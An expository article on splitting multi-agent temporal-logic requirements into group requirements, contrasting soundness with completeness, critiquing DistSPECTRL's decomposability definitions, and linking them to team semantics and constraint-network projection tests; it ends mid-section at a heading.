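# Splitting a multi-agent requirement into requirements on groups of agents, and when the parts guarantee the whole

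## Team requirements, group requirements and what a sound split must deliver

A multi-agent system is a collection of agents, such as warehouse robots, cars in a platoon or units in a simulated battle, that act at the same time in a shared environment. Its builders usually want the team as a whole to meet some requirement, such as that no two robots collide or that everyone meets at the depot. Designing for such a requirement, or checking it, means considering all the agents at once, and the work grows steeply with their number. Engineers therefore often replace the team requirement with several smaller ones, each of which mentions only one group of agents, and then design, train or verify group by group, which can greatly reduce the work. Researchers in control theory, program verification and multi-agent reinforcement learning (where agents learn by trial, error and reward) have all studied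 this approach. Whether the team still does what its builders wanted depends on how the smaller requirements relate to the original one.

### Agents, trajectories and predicates

At each time step, every agent in a team of N agents has a state (for a robot, perhaps its position and battery charge) and takes an action. The agents' states together form the joint state, and their actions together form the joint action. A joint trajectory, written ζ, is the alternating sequence of joint states and joint actions in one run of the whole team, up to a final step T.

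A predicate is a yes-or-no test on a state. *DistSPECTRL* (Eappen and Jagannathan, 2022), a framework for training teams from written specifications, distinguishes local predicates, which depend on one agent's state, from global predicates, which depend on the joint state. Its local "reach" predicate holds for a robot when each of the robot's coordinates is within distance 1 of a target. The global version holds only when all the agents pass this test for their targets at the same time.

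A requirement φ is true or false of a whole trajectory. Eappen and Jagannathan write φ(ζ, n) for the same requirement evaluated only on the agents in a subset n. Even when n contains a single robot, ζ is still the joint trajectory, and the rest of the team may have got in that robot's way. The wording of φ stays the same when the set of agents shrinks, which can greatly change what φ demands. In one of their examples, a team must collect x fruits and each of the N robots can carry at most x/N. Evaluated on half the team, φ still requires all x fruits, which those robots cannot collect.

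A group requirement can be any condition that mentions only the agents in one subset, and many useful ones look nothing like φ, the team requirement they replace.

### Always, eventually, and, or

Temporal logic gives fixed meanings to the few words needed to state requirements over time. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents trained on temporal logic formulas, defines "always p" to mean that p holds at every step from now on, and "eventually p" to mean that p holds at least once in the future. "p and q" requires both, and "p or q" requires at least one. Signal temporal logic, a variant common in control engineering, adds time windows, as in "eventually, between minute 5 and minute 10". Eappen and Jagannathan write "achieve" for "eventually" and "ensuring" for "always", and use a semicolon for "and after that".

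A team requirement can change meaning when "always" or "eventually" is applied to each robot separately. "Always (robot 1 is clear of the wall and robot 2 is clear of the wall)" means the same as "always robot 1 is clear, and always robot 2 is clear", so it splits into one requirement per robot. "Eventually (robot 1 is at the depot and robot 2 is at the depot)" doesn't split this way, because two robots that visit the depot on different days satisfy both individual requirements without ever being there together. The reverse holds for "or". "Eventually (p or q)" means the same as "eventually p, or eventually q", but "always at least one robot is on guard" lets the robots take turns, so neither has to be on guard always.

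An older division classifies requirements by the kind of failure. A safety requirement rules out something bad. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this precise by requiring that every violation happen at an identifiable point, after which no continuation of the execution can repair it. One of its examples is mutual exclusion, where the bad thing is two processes simultaneously running code that only one may run at a time. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, so any finite execution can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. The paper proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a requirement that combines the two, such as "reach the depot without colliding", is an ordinary case.

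A requirement with a deadline, such as "reach the depot within 500 steps", is a safety property by the 1985 definition, because a team can violate it irreparably at step 500. In practice, it is still useful to distinguish safety requirements from task requirements, a convenient name for any demand that the agents achieve something, with or without a deadline. A team that never moves meets most safety requirements but fails nearly every task. Similarly, a shield, meaning a filter that removes an agent's unsafe actions, can prevent a robot from colliding but does not make it deliver parcels.

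### Sound, complete and exact

To split a requirement, one first chooses groups of agents. In a partition, every agent belongs to exactly one group, while in a cover, every agent belongs to at least one. For four robots, {1,2} and {3,4} form a partition, while {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4} form a cover. The difference is important for collisions because no group in that partition contains both robot 2 and robot 3, so no group requirement can refer to the distance between them.

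Now suppose someone proposes group requirements φ₁ to φ_J as a replacement for φ. The decomposition is *sound* if meeting all of them implies meeting the team requirement:

φ₁ and φ₂ and … and φ_J ⇒ φ

A split is *complete* if φ implies every group requirement, so that the split excludes no acceptable behaviour. It is *exact* if it is both sound and complete.

Two robots and a one-lane bridge are enough to show the differences. The team requirement is that the robots are never on the bridge together. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, use a toy system of just this shape, with joint states 00, 01 and 10 safe and 11 unsafe. Read 0 as "off the bridge" and 1 as "on it", with robot 1 first, and consider some requirements on each robot alone:

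| Robot 1 must | Robot 2 must | Joint states permitted | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do as it likes | do as it likes | 00, 01, 10, 11 | no | yes |
| stay off | do as it likes | 00, 01 | yes | no |
| stay off | stay off | 00 | yes | no |
| stay on | do as it likes | 10, 11 | no | no |

No pair of single-robot requirements is exact here. To be complete, robot 1's requirement must permit both 0 and 1, because each occurs in some safe joint state, and the same is true for robot 2. But then the two requirements together permit 11, which is unsafe. Putting both robots in one group gives an exact split but does not simplify the problem.

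A better compromise is to divide the time. Robot 1 may use the bridge only in even minutes and robot 2 only in odd ones, and each must be off the bridge when its minute ends. This split is sound, and both robots get across. It is still incomplete, because it forbids many harmless crossings outside a robot's assigned minutes. An incomplete split takes away some of the team's freedom, perhaps a lot of it, but a safety argument can tolerate that. It can't tolerate an unsound split, because the robots could then meet their individual requirements and still violate the team's.

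Soundness goes by several names. Charitidou and Dimarogonas (2021), in *Signal Temporal Logic Task Decomposition via Convex Optimization*, look for one formula per disjoint sub-team such that the conjunction implies the team's formula, and do not require the converse. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, call a decomposition "correct" when the network meets the global specification whenever every local one is met. Karimadini and Lin (2011), in *Cooperative Tasking for Deterministic Specification Automata*, look for subtasks that satisfy the team's specification when each agent fulfils its own, and stress that not every task has them. The two properties that Eappen and Jagannathan define, MA-Distributive and MA-Decomposable, are forms of completeness, in which the whole implies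 the parts, so "decomposable" in their sense does not guarantee that meeting the parts meets the whole.

### Why people split requirements

For N agents, the number of joint states is the number of states of one agent raised to the power N. If a robot can be in 100 states, ten robots can be in 10²⁰. Joint actions multiply in the same way. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) gives the example of N agents with 10 actions each, which have 10^N joint actions. Brorholt and colleagues point out that computing a shield takes time exponential in the number of state variables, and Kanno and colleagues describe a similar worst case for computing control inputs from temporal-logic formulas.

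The number of states needed to track a team's progress can also grow exponentially with the number of agents. Suppose each of N agents must complete K subtasks in order. A training program typically tracks their progress with a task monitor, a finite automaton whose states record which stage has been reached. A single central monitor must distinguish every combination of stages across the team, and Eappen and Jagannathan estimate that it needs on the order of K^N states. If each agent keeps its own monitor, the total is on the order of NK. With 5 subtasks and 10 agents, the central monitor needs roughly 9.8 million states, while the separate monitors need about 50 in total.

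The argument applies only when the subtasks are local. When every step is joint ("all gather at P, then all gather at Q"), the agents change stage together and a central monitor needs only about K states. The experiments in *DistSPECTRL* are consistent with this. For three agents with two joint gatherings, central and distributed monitors did about equally well, at 100% and 99.62% satisfaction. For eight units in the game StarCraft 2, with a mix of local and joint steps, the central version scored 0% and the distributed one 86.79%. The two tasks differ in many ways besides the monitor, so the contrast is only suggestive, though *DistSPECTRL* attributes a large part of it to the explosion of monitor states.

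Eappen and Jagannathan describe warehouse robots that must all gather at one point at the same time for a damage inspection. Rewriting "all gather" as "each robot goes there" would make the step local, so the lightweight monitors could check it. The rewritten requirement is complete but unsound, because the robots could satisfy it by arriving one by one, and the warehouse might then pay for many inspections instead of one.

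Splits that respect the original requirement can also save computing time. Finkbeiner, Geier and Passing (2021), in *Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis*, divided specifications by the variables that each part controls and then automatically generated a program for each part. On a buffer benchmark with three receivers, one tool finished in 28 seconds with the split, but neither of the two tools they tried finished within an hour without it. The split did not help on small benchmarks. Kanno and colleagues focus on a further drawback of small groups. Each group has to treat the others as a source of uncertainty, so every group must plan more cautiously as the partition gets finer.

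### Three questions that people run together

Somebody who says that a requirement "decomposes" may be answering any of these:

1. Do the group requirements logically imply the team requirement?
2. Can each group actually meet its own requirement?
3. Does evidence gathered on a group alone still hold when all the groups act together?

Whether the group requirements imply φ is a question of logic, and one can often settle it on paper before any agent exists. But implication alone is easy to achieve. Group requirements that contradict one another imply everything, including φ, so a set of impossible requirements counts as a sound decomposition. This seems to be why Charitidou and Dimarogonas add a proviso to their problem statement, that the implication has to hold for a trajectory that meets all the group formulas, "if such" a trajectory exists.

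Even that proviso does not ensure that a group can bring such a trajectory about. A requirement is realisable if some policy meets it, given what the agents see and control. Brorholt and colleagues consider a platoon of cars, each following the one ahead, with the team requirement that every gap stays above 0 and below 200 metres. If each controlled car is required to keep the gap in front of it within those bounds, the conjunction of these requirements is exactly the team requirement. Yet only the rearmost car can guarantee its own requirement unaided. Any other car may be hit from behind, and a crash leaves it damaged and at a standstill, unable to control the gap ahead. The paper's remedy is an assume-guarantee contract, under which each car may assume that the car behind will not hit it.

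Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that the whole is realisable if and only if the parts are, provided that no two parts control the same output variable and that the parts recombine into exactly the original specification. The platoon does not easily meet these conditions, because the gap between two moving cars depends on both of them. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) reports Pnueli and Rosner's result that realisability is undecidable for temporal-logic specifications with two agents who each have incomplete information, so no algorithm can decide it correctly in every such case.

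Whether test results for a single agent carry over to the team is an empirical question. Suppose a robot trained and tested in an empty hall always reaches the depot in time. The requirement φ(ζ, n) concerns joint trajectories, in which other robots queue at the same door, and the tests sampled none of those. Brorholt and colleagues identify a case where this mismatch does not arise. If the dependencies among agents contain no cycle, one can train the agents in order, each after the agents that influence it, and every agent then sees the same distribution of observations in training as in the finished team. The argument does not apply when agents influence each other.

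Recent work on language-model agents raises the same concern. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents which pass individual evaluations can still fail as a system, often only after many rounds of interaction, and recommends testing the assembled system in a sandbox. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also advises deployers to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even among agents individually judged safe.

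Some of these failures come from a faulty inference about the team rather than from faulty evidence. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, each unable to reach a forbidden capability alone, can reach it when they combine their capabilities. The smallest case needs three capabilities and one rule that makes the forbidden one depend on having the other two together. The bridge example fails in the same way. Each agent's test result is correct, and repeating the tests would not change it. The error is in concluding that the team cannot do something because neither agent can, and finding it requires examining the requirements before any testing starts.

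## Checking which way the implication runs

In both properties that Eappen and Jagannathan define, the implication runs from the team to the groups. A safety argument needs the implication from the groups to the team, so neither property, despite how it sounds, justifies making that argument group by group.

### MA-Distributive and MA-Decomposable

Write 𝒩 for the whole team of N agents. A requirement φ is *MA-Distributive* if, for any two groups n₁ and n₂ that share no agent,

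φ(ζ, n₁ ∪ n₂) ⇒ φ(ζ, n₁) and φ(ζ, n₂)

Whenever φ holds for the two groups combined, it also holds for each group separately. "Every robot is at the depot at noon" has this property.

*MA-Decomposable* concerns only the full team. A requirement has this property if there is a whole number k from 1 to N − 1, called the decomposability factor, and a division of the team into J groups such that

φ(ζ, 𝒩) ⇒ φ_k(ζ, 𝒩), where φ_k(ζ, 𝒩) = φ(ζ, n₁) and … and φ(ζ, n_J)

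The number of groups, J, is N/k rounded down, and each group must contain at least k agents but fewer than N. For example, ten agents with k = 3 could form groups of three, three and four. The paper describes the groups as a partition, although its formula requires only that no agent belong to every group, which some overlapping groups would also satisfy.

MA-Decomposable is the weaker of the two properties, because it needs only one suitable partition. For example, four robots might have the requirement "the group has at least two members, and all of them stay inside the fence". If the team meets it, so do the pairs {1,2} and {3,4}, so the requirement is MA-Decomposable with k = 2. It isn't MA-Distributive, because a pair can meet it when neither robot could alone.

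### The proof, and a range that is too wide

By Theorem 3 in *DistSPECTRL*, every MA-Distributive requirement is also MA-Decomposable, with every factor k from 1 to N − 1. The proof removes one group at a time. Suppose φ holds for the whole team, and the team is divided into groups n₁ to n_J. Group n₁ has no agents in common with the rest of the team, so by MA-Distributivity φ holds for n₁ and for the remainder. The same step then separates n₂ from the remainder, and so on. After J − 1 steps, φ holds for every group, and the conjunction of these results is φ_k.

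A shorter argument starts with any smaller group m inside a group n. Since m and the rest of n share no agent and together make up n, MA-Distributive gives that φ(ζ, n) implies φ(ζ, m). MA-Distributive therefore means that when φ holds for a group, it also holds for every smaller group inside it. So if φ holds for the team, it holds for every group in a partition of the team.

The implication is right, but the range of k is too wide. When k exceeds N/2, there are too few agents to form two groups of at least k, so the only possible group is the whole team. The definition rules this out by requiring fewer than N agents in each group. The paper's appendix describes a requirement on ten agents as MA-Decomposable "with factor 8", but ten agents can't be partitioned into groups of eight or nine. The routine that the proof uses to form groups puts all ten agents together, so φ₈ is φ itself and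 the theorem reduces to "φ implies φ".

The correct range is k ≤ N/2. The correction matters little, because the definition requires only one suitable k, and k = 1 always works when there are at least two agents. It also doesn't affect the paper's training method, because that method enlarges the groups in stages until the whole team trains together. But "factor 8" does not mean that groups of eight can substitute for a team of ten.

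Eappen and Jagannathan also note that every requirement built from the "reach" predicates in their language is MA-Distributive. They recommend k = 2 over k = 1, which they call trivial because the global and local versions of "reach" coincide for a single robot. With k = 1, "all gather" becomes "each robot goes there", the unsound rewriting from the warehouse example.

### What the groups' results can show

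Eappen and Jagannathan describe φ_k as a way to "approximate" φ on smaller groups. That is fair, as long as one remembers that φ_k permits every behaviour that φ permits, and usually many more. So φ_k is necessary for φ, but nothing in either definition or in the theorem makes it sufficient.

A necessary condition is useful for monitoring. If any group fails φ, the team has failed φ too, so a monitor that watches the groups never raises a false alarm. But it can miss a failure, so the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the team satisfies φ. Success rates are limited in the same way. Suppose that in 97% of a team's runs every group satisfies φ. Then the team satisfies φ in at most 97% of those runs, and possibly in none. A safety argument needs a lower bound on the team's success rate, and the groups' rate gives only an upper bound.

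Training needs only the implication from φ to φ_k. A policy that satisfies φ also satisfies φ_k, so learning φ_k first excludes no solution to the full problem, and the last stage can then handle whatever φ_k left out. This implication is not enough if someone stops at φ_k, or uses "decomposable" in a safety case in the sense it has in a paper on training, because a policy can satisfy φ_k and still violate φ.

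### The test that soundness needs

For a given division into groups, the test is whether, on every joint trajectory ζ,

φ(ζ, n₁) and … and φ(ζ, n_J) ⇒ φ(ζ, 𝒩)

Work outside reinforcement learning often starts from this direction. *Synchronized Task Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2009) requires that fulfilling the agents' subtasks implies fulfilling the team's specification. It then examines when the subtasks, run in parallel, are bisimilar to the original task, which roughly means that each can match the other's moves step by step. Such a split would be exact, and the paper gives a counterexample showing that some specifications have no exact split. Kanno and colleagues look for conditions under which a decomposition is correct for every partition, so that an engineer can regroup the agents without repeating the proof.

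A single joint trajectory on which every group meets its part but the team does not meet φ is enough to refute soundness. One can look for such a trajectory by assuming that the groups meet their parts and asking how their behavior can still differ. They may act at different times, make different choices, or come into conflict across a boundary that no group requirement mentions.

To prove soundness, it is enough to show that φ holds for the union of two disjoint groups whenever it holds for each. One can then add the groups one at a time, reversing the steps in the proof of Theorem 3.

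"Every joint trajectory" may be restricted to those that the system can produce, and this can change whether a split is sound. Suppose the depot has a door that locks behind each robot until morning. Two groups that gather there at different times of the evening will then both be inside once the later one arrives, so the split of "all gather at the depot" becomes sound. A safety argument that uses this split should mention the door, because replacing it could make the split unsound.

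### Five requirements, both ways

The table shows both tests applied to five requirements. Each requirement is worded the same way for the team and for the groups, and the team is partitioned into at least two groups.

| Requirement φ | If the team meets φ, does every group? | If every group meets φ, does the team? | Why one direction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents are at the goal at the same moment | Yes | No | Groups may arrive at different times |
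| All agents do A, or all do B | Yes | No | One group may do A and another B |
| Every two agents stay at least 2 metres apart | Yes | No | No group requirement covers pairs from different groups |
| At least one agent stays on watch | No | Yes | The only agent on watch may be in another group |
| The agents collect x fruits, each carrying at most x/N | No | Only vacuously | No smaller group can carry x fruits |

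The first three requirements (gathering, agreeing and not colliding) are MA-Distributive, and therefore MA-Decomposable, but all three fail the test for soundness. People build multi-agent systems to meet requirements like these, and neither definition excludes them.

The first row repeats the case of two robots that visit the depot on different days, with groups in place of single robots.

The second row fails because the groups may choose differently. *DistSPECTRL* contains a related case, in which the robots must either each reach a point P in their own time or all reach a point Q together. If one robot goes to Q while the others go to P, the team satisfies neither alternative. Eappen and Jagannathan make the agents wait for one another at such branches and take a majority vote, which ensures the agreement that the group requirements don't guarantee.

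Four robots on a line can meet the separation requirement within each group and still violate it as a team. Robots 1 and 2 form one group, at 0 and 2 metres, and robots 3 and 4 form the other, at 1 and 3 metres. The robots in each group are exactly 2 metres apart, as required, but robots 1 and 3 are only 1 metre apart. The share of pairs that go unchecked grows quickly as the groups shrink. Ten robots form 45 pairs. Two groups of five cover 20 of them, and five groups of two cover only 5.

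For the requirement to keep watch, the implication runs the other way. If any one group keeps somebody on watch, so does the team. Splitting this requirement among all the groups is therefore sound but wasteful, since five groups would post at least five agents where one would do. Monitoring each group would raise false alarms, because the team may have somebody on watch even when a particular group does not. Although the split is sound, the requirement is neither MA-Distributive nor MA-Decomposable, so a reader who used those definitions to decide whether a split is safe would reject the only useful sound split in the table.

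Eappen and Jagannathan use the fruit case to show that not every requirement has their two properties. They argue that this one has neither, because the team can succeed while every smaller group fails. Formally, the parts do imply the whole, but only vacuously, because no group can ever meet its part. The argument assumes that each robot makes a single trip. If robots could unload and go back for more, one group might collect all x fruits by itself. The implication from parts to whole would then no longer be vacuous, since the team would also have collected at least x.

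The fruit requirement does split if the groups' requirements can differ from the team's. If each of the N robots makes one trip and can carry at most x/N fruits, the team collects x fruits only if every robot comes back full. Requiring each group of m robots to collect m·x/N fruits is therefore an exact split. The definitions in *DistSPECTRL* only test splits that apply the same φ to every group, so a requirement that fails them may still have a good split of another kind.

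For some requirements, such as "Exactly two robots are charging at any time", the implication fails in both directions when the same wording is applied to each group. If a team has two groups and each always has one robot charging, the team meets the requirement but neither group does. If both groups meet it, four robots are charging, so the team does not.

### Rules for "always", "eventually", "and" and "or"

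One can often tell which way the implication runs for a long requirement by starting with its shortest parts and working up through the logical operators that join them. Suppose that for both φ and ψ the implication runs from any team to its groups and from the groups back to the team. Some operators preserve both directions, while others preserve only the one from team to groups.

"And" preserves both directions of the implication, because the team meets "φ and ψ" exactly when it meets φ and it meets ψ, and one can apply the implication to each separately. "Always φ" also preserves both directions, because it is a large conjunction with one copy of φ for each time step, and one can apply the implication at every step.

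"Eventually φ" preserves only the implication from the team to the groups. If the team meets φ at some moment, every group meets φ at that moment. The converse can fail because the groups may meet φ at different moments, as at the depot. "φ or ψ" also preserves only this direction. If the team meets φ, every group meets φ, and the same holds for ψ. But if one group meets only φ and another only ψ, the team may meet neither.

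Both failures come from the order of two quantifiers. The team requirement has the form "there is a moment such that, for every group, …", and the split has the form "for every group, there is a moment such that …". The first implies the second, but the second does not imply the first. The same problem affects other operators with an implicit "there is". *DistSPECTRL*'s semicolon, which means "and after that", requires a step at which the first task is over and the second begins. When the requirement is split by group, that step can be different for each group. "φ until ψ" has the same problem.

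"Or" needs care because the alternatives may concern different agents. "Robot 1 is on guard or robot 2 is on guard" lets one robot do the job for both, rather than offering the team a choice between two joint behaviours. The implication therefore runs in the direction shown in the fourth row of the table, not the second. The notes for WSU's *CEG 7370*, a course on distributed computing, list the corresponding law, that "always p, or always q" implies "always (p or q)". The reverse does not hold, because the robots may take turns on guard.

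Negating a requirement reverses the direction of the implication. If φ passes from any team to all its smaller groups, then "not φ" passes from any one group up to the team, because a team that satisfied φ would have no group that violates it. For example, "the robots are never all in the charging bay at once" is the negation of "at some moment all the robots are in the charging bay". If one group never has all its members in the bay together, then neither does the team. But a team that meets the requirement may contain a pair of robots that are often in the bay together.

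These rules are safe to apply, but they miss some requirements that split exactly. One example is "eventually always", as in "from some moment on, all robots are parked", even though it contains an "eventually". Each group has a moment after which its own robots stay parked, and from the latest of these moments on, all robots are parked. A latest moment must exist because a team has finitely many agents. In *Team Semantics for the Specification and Verification of Hyperproperties*, Krebs, Meier and colleagues (2017) describe a system where the corresponding step fails. It has infinitely many possible runs, and the n-th run stops after n steps, so every run stops but no single deadline holds for all of them.

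Another approach is to rewrite the requirement so that the rules give the desired direction. Leahy, Jones and Vasile (2020) do this for robots with different capabilities in *Fast Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Heterogeneous Teams*. Before splitting "eventually (p and q)" between two sub-teams, they replace "eventually" with "always" over the same time window. For an "or", they keep only one branch. In both cases, the meanings of the operators ensure that the new, stricter requirement implies the old one.

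The paper's stated aim is that satisfying the new formulas in parallel should imply satisfying the original. However, its propositions about the rewriting rules concern a weaker property called eligibility. An assignment of robots to tasks is eligible if it provides enough robots with the required capabilities, regardless of travel time or deadlines. The paper proves that eligibility is necessary for satisfying a formula, and says near the end that an eligible assignment may have no feasible plan. So proving that eligibility for the new formulas implies eligibility for the original doesn't prove that the same implication holds for satisfaction. The rules are sound, but a reader who wants the guarantee has to prove the implication for satisfaction separately.

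In that setting, extra robots cannot make a satisfied task fail, because a basic task requires *at least* a certain number of robots with each capability at a site, and robots from another sub-team can only raise the count. The language has no negation, so the same holds for every formula in it. This makes the parts-to-whole direction much easier than in *DistSPECTRL*, where the basic predicate requires *all* the agents in the group to be somewhere and one added agent can make it false.

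### The same properties in team semantics

Logicians have studied these directions under other names. In ordinary logic, a formula is true or false of a single situation. Team semantics, which Wilfrid Hodges introduced in the 1990s, evaluates a formula on a set of situations, called a team. Krebs and colleagues applied the idea to temporal logic, where a team is a set of traces, and each trace records step by step which basic statements are true. They intended the traces to represent alternative runs of one system, mainly for stating security properties. But each trace can equally represent one agent in a single joint run, so that a group of agents is represented by a team.

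A set cannot contain the same element twice, so two robots that were in the same positions at the same times would count as one trace, and their collision would not appear in the model. *Temporal Team Semantics Revisited* (2021) instead uses multisets, which suit agents better because they can contain the same trace more than once.

The definitions then carry over almost word for word. Lück and Vilander (2019), in *On the Succinctness of Atoms of Dependency*, give a standard list. With "group" in place of "team", it reads:

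- A requirement is *downward closed* if, whenever it holds for a group, it holds for every smaller group inside it.
- It is *union closed* if, whenever it holds for several groups, it holds for their union.
- It is *upward closed* if, whenever it holds for a group, it holds for every larger group that contains it.
- It is *flat* if it holds for a group exactly when it holds for each member alone.

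Leaving aside the empty group, MA-Distributive is downward closure. Union closure gives soundness for every partition. *Possible and impossible conditionals for team logics* (2026) notes that upward closure, a stronger property, implies union closure. The requirement "at least one agent stays on watch" is upward closed, so it passes from the groups to the team.

Definitions of union closure differ slightly, and the difference can matter when groups overlap. *Temporal Team Semantics Revisited* states it for disjoint unions, which is what a partition needs. For a cover, in which groups may share agents, that version can be too weak. For example, the requirement "an even number of members are on watch" passes from disjoint groups to their union, because the sum of two even numbers is even. But if robots 1, 2 and 3 are all on watch, the groups {1,2} and {2,3} each have two members on watch, while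 their union has three. This problem doesn't arise for downward-closed requirements, because one can first remove the shared agents from one of the groups.

Krebs and colleagues compare two versions of "eventually" that closely match *DistSPECTRL*'s global and local predicates. In the synchronous version, all the traces must satisfy the condition at the same step, while in the asynchronous version each trace may satisfy it at a different step. Their counterexample to union closure has two traces, one where p is true only at step 0 and one where p is true only at step 1. Each trace alone satisfies "eventually p", but the pair does not satisfy the synchronous version because p is never true in both traces at the same step. Krebs and colleagues show that temporal logic with synchronous operators is downward closed but neither union closed nor flat, and that the asynchronous logic has all three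 properties.

Team semantics has two kinds of "or", which help distinguish requirements that sound alike in English. The usual "or" lets the team divide into two groups, one for each alternative. Lück (2020) points out in *On the Complexity of Linear Temporal Logic with Team Semantics* that "eventually p, or eventually p" is therefore not the same as "eventually p". For robots, the longer formula means that the team may gather in two groups at different times, while the shorter one means that the whole team must gather at once. The Boolean "or" requires the whole team to take the same alternative. "All do A or all do B" uses the Boolean "or", while "each agent does A or B" uses the dividing one and splits exactly.

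*Set Semantics for Asynchronous TeamLTL* (2023) adds the Boolean "or" to a flat temporal logic. The resulting logic is still downward closed, and each of its formulas is equivalent to a Boolean "or" of flat formulas. For such requirements, the team has to agree on one alternative at the start, and then each agent can be given its own part without loss.

Flatness is equivalent to downward closure and union closure together, apart from a convention about the empty group. Suppose that each group's requirement has the same wording as the team's, and that φ splits exactly for every partition. One of those partitions puts every agent in a group by itself, so φ must be equivalent to the same requirement on each agent alone. That makes φ flat, and a flat requirement involves no coordination, only a rule that each agent follows individually, such as "stay inside the fence". Krebs and colleagues remark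 that their flat, asynchronous logic is essentially the classical logic of single traces with some universal quantification added. The team requirement of Kanno and colleagues is almost flat, with one formula for each agent's own behaviour, and their difficulties come from the assumptions that groups make about their neighbours.

*The flattening operator in team-based logics* (Durand, Kontinen and colleagues, 2025) separates the two halves of flatness. A formula is *downwards flat* if its truth for a team implies its truth for each member, and *upwards flat* if its truth for each member implies its truth for the team. The paper studies an operator, also due to Hodges, that replaces any formula with the condition that each member satisfies it alone. This is the same operation as forming φ₁ in *DistSPECTRL*. In one of the paper's examples, the statement that a variable has a constant value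 across the team is downwards flat but not flat. For robots, this could be "all of them use the same version of the map". Any single robot meets that requirement, whatever map it has, so checking the robots one by one cannot show whether the team meets it.

Checking every pair of agents would show whether they all agree on the map, since any disagreement would appear in at least one pair. Durand and colleagues call this kind of requirement 2-coherent. Minimum separation is another example, and the partitions in the table failed to guarantee it because they left out most of the pairs.

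## Finding how many agents must be considered together

A minimum-separation requirement splits exactly if the groups include every pair of robots. Other requirements need every three agents considered together, and some need the whole team. For a team of fixed size, one test determines whether a requirement splits exactly across any proposed set of groups. The test works whether or not the groups overlap, and its result doesn't depend on how the group requirements are later worded.

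### Projecting the acceptable behaviours and putting them back together

Let A be the set of joint behaviours that satisfy the team requirement. A behaviour here can be a single joint state or a whole trajectory, depending on what the requirement is about. The test has three steps:

1. For each group, list every group behaviour that occurs in at least one joint behaviour in A. This list is the *projection* of A onto the group.
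2. Collect all the joint behaviours whose part for each group is on that group's list. This is the intersection of the projected requirements.
3. Compare the result with A.

The intersection always contains A, because the parts of every acceptable joint behaviour are on the lists. If the two sets are equal, the lists are an exact split. If the intersection is larger, the lists allow an unacceptable joint behaviour, and every other complete split over the same groups allows it too. A complete split must allow every entry on each group's list, since each entry occurs in some acceptable joint behaviour, so it cannot be stricter than the lists.

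The one-lane bridge is a small case of this. Each robot's list contains both 0 and 1, so the forbidden state 11 comes back.

For a partition, one can do step 3 by counting. The groups share no agents, so the intersection contains every combination of entries from the lists, and the split is exact only if the number of acceptable joint behaviours equals the product of the lists' lengths. The bridge has three acceptable states but 2 × 2 = 4 combinations, so the split is not exact. A partition gives an exact split only when nothing one group does limits what another group may do. Most requirements about coordination don't meet this condition, so their groups have to overlap.

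### Three switches

Suppose three agents each control a switch, and at most two switches may be on. Seven of the eight joint states are acceptable, all except 111. Now let the groups be the three pairs of agents. For agents 1 and 2, the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 all occur in acceptable states (11 occurs when the third switch is off), and the same is true of the other two pairs. Each pair requirement therefore allows every combination, so their intersection contains all eight states, including 111. No set of pair requirements can exclude 111 and still permit the other seven states.

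Small changes to the requirement change the outcome:

| Requirement on the three switches | What each pair may do | States that come back |
|---|---|---|
| At most one is on | 00, 01, 10 | None, so the split is exact |
| At most two are on | Anything | 111 |
| Exactly two are on | 01, 10, 11 | 111 |
| An even number are on | Anything | 001, 010, 100, 111 |

In a larger team, "at most m are on" needs groups of at least m + 1 agents, because any m agents may all be on at once. Every set of m + 1 agents must also lie inside some group. If one such set doesn't, the agents in it can turn on their switches while everyone else's stay off, and no group will contain more than m that are on. "An even number are on" needs a group containing the whole team, because whatever all but one of the agents do, the last one can still make the total even.

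With three agents, "at most two are on" means the same as "at least one is off", which has the same form as the requirement to keep watch. The switches therefore have sound splits too. For example, forbidding agents 1 and 2 to be on together excludes 111, but it also excludes 110, which the requirement allows. The projection test doesn't find such splits because it detects only exact ones. Finding them requires the restricted projection, a shorter list containing only the group behaviours that are acceptable whatever the other agents do.

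The test rules out any exact split of "eventually all at the depot" into requirements on smaller groups, whatever their size. In a team of three, suppose only robots 1 and 2 are at the depot at noon, only 2 and 3 at one o'clock, and only 1 and 3 at two. Every pair has met there, but the three have never been there together. With N robots, a different one can be missing at each of N moments, so every group of N − 1 gathers but the whole team never does.

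Fewer robots need to be considered together when the time window is short. If there are only M moments at which the robots could gather, a team that never gathers has at least one robot absent at each of them. Choosing one absent robot for each moment gives a group of at most M robots that also never gathers, so it is enough to check every group of M robots. With a single fixed moment, such as noon, one can check each robot individually.

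### What the test costs, and what passing it leaves open

Researchers in databases and constraint satisfaction have studied this test for decades, with variables in place of agents. Gottlob (2011), in *On Minimal Constraint Networks*, considers the version that uses every group of at most k variables and proves that deciding whether anything comes back is coNP-complete for every k ≥ 2. A returned behaviour is easy to verify once found, but no known method is fast in every case at finding one or showing that none exists. If each variable has only two values, the test is tractable for pairs and becomes hard at k = 3.

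These results also require the full list of acceptable joint behaviours. For ten robots with 100 states each, that list could have close to 10²⁰ entries. In practice, the test is therefore most useful on a reduced model of the requirement, with states such as on/off or inside/outside, or as a guide when looking for a single counterexample by hand, as in the gathering example.

Gottlob's main result concerns requirements that pass. Suppose four robots each choose a numbered zone, and the acceptable joint choices are 1121, 1221, 2112 and 3412, from one of his examples. The pair lists are exact here, but the robots can still reach a dead end by following them one pair at a time. Robots 1 and 2 both choose zone 1, which their list allows because of 1121. Robot 3 then chooses zone 1 too, which the list for robots 2 and 3 allows because of 2112. Robots 1 and 3 are now both in zone 1, which no acceptable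 joint choice allows.

Gottlob proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find even one acceptable joint behaviour from the pair lists, although every entry on the lists belongs to at least one such behaviour. So while an exact split guarantees that the team meets its requirement if all the groups meet theirs, it gives overlapping groups no quick way to find a joint behaviour that meets them.

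### One requirement applied to every k agents

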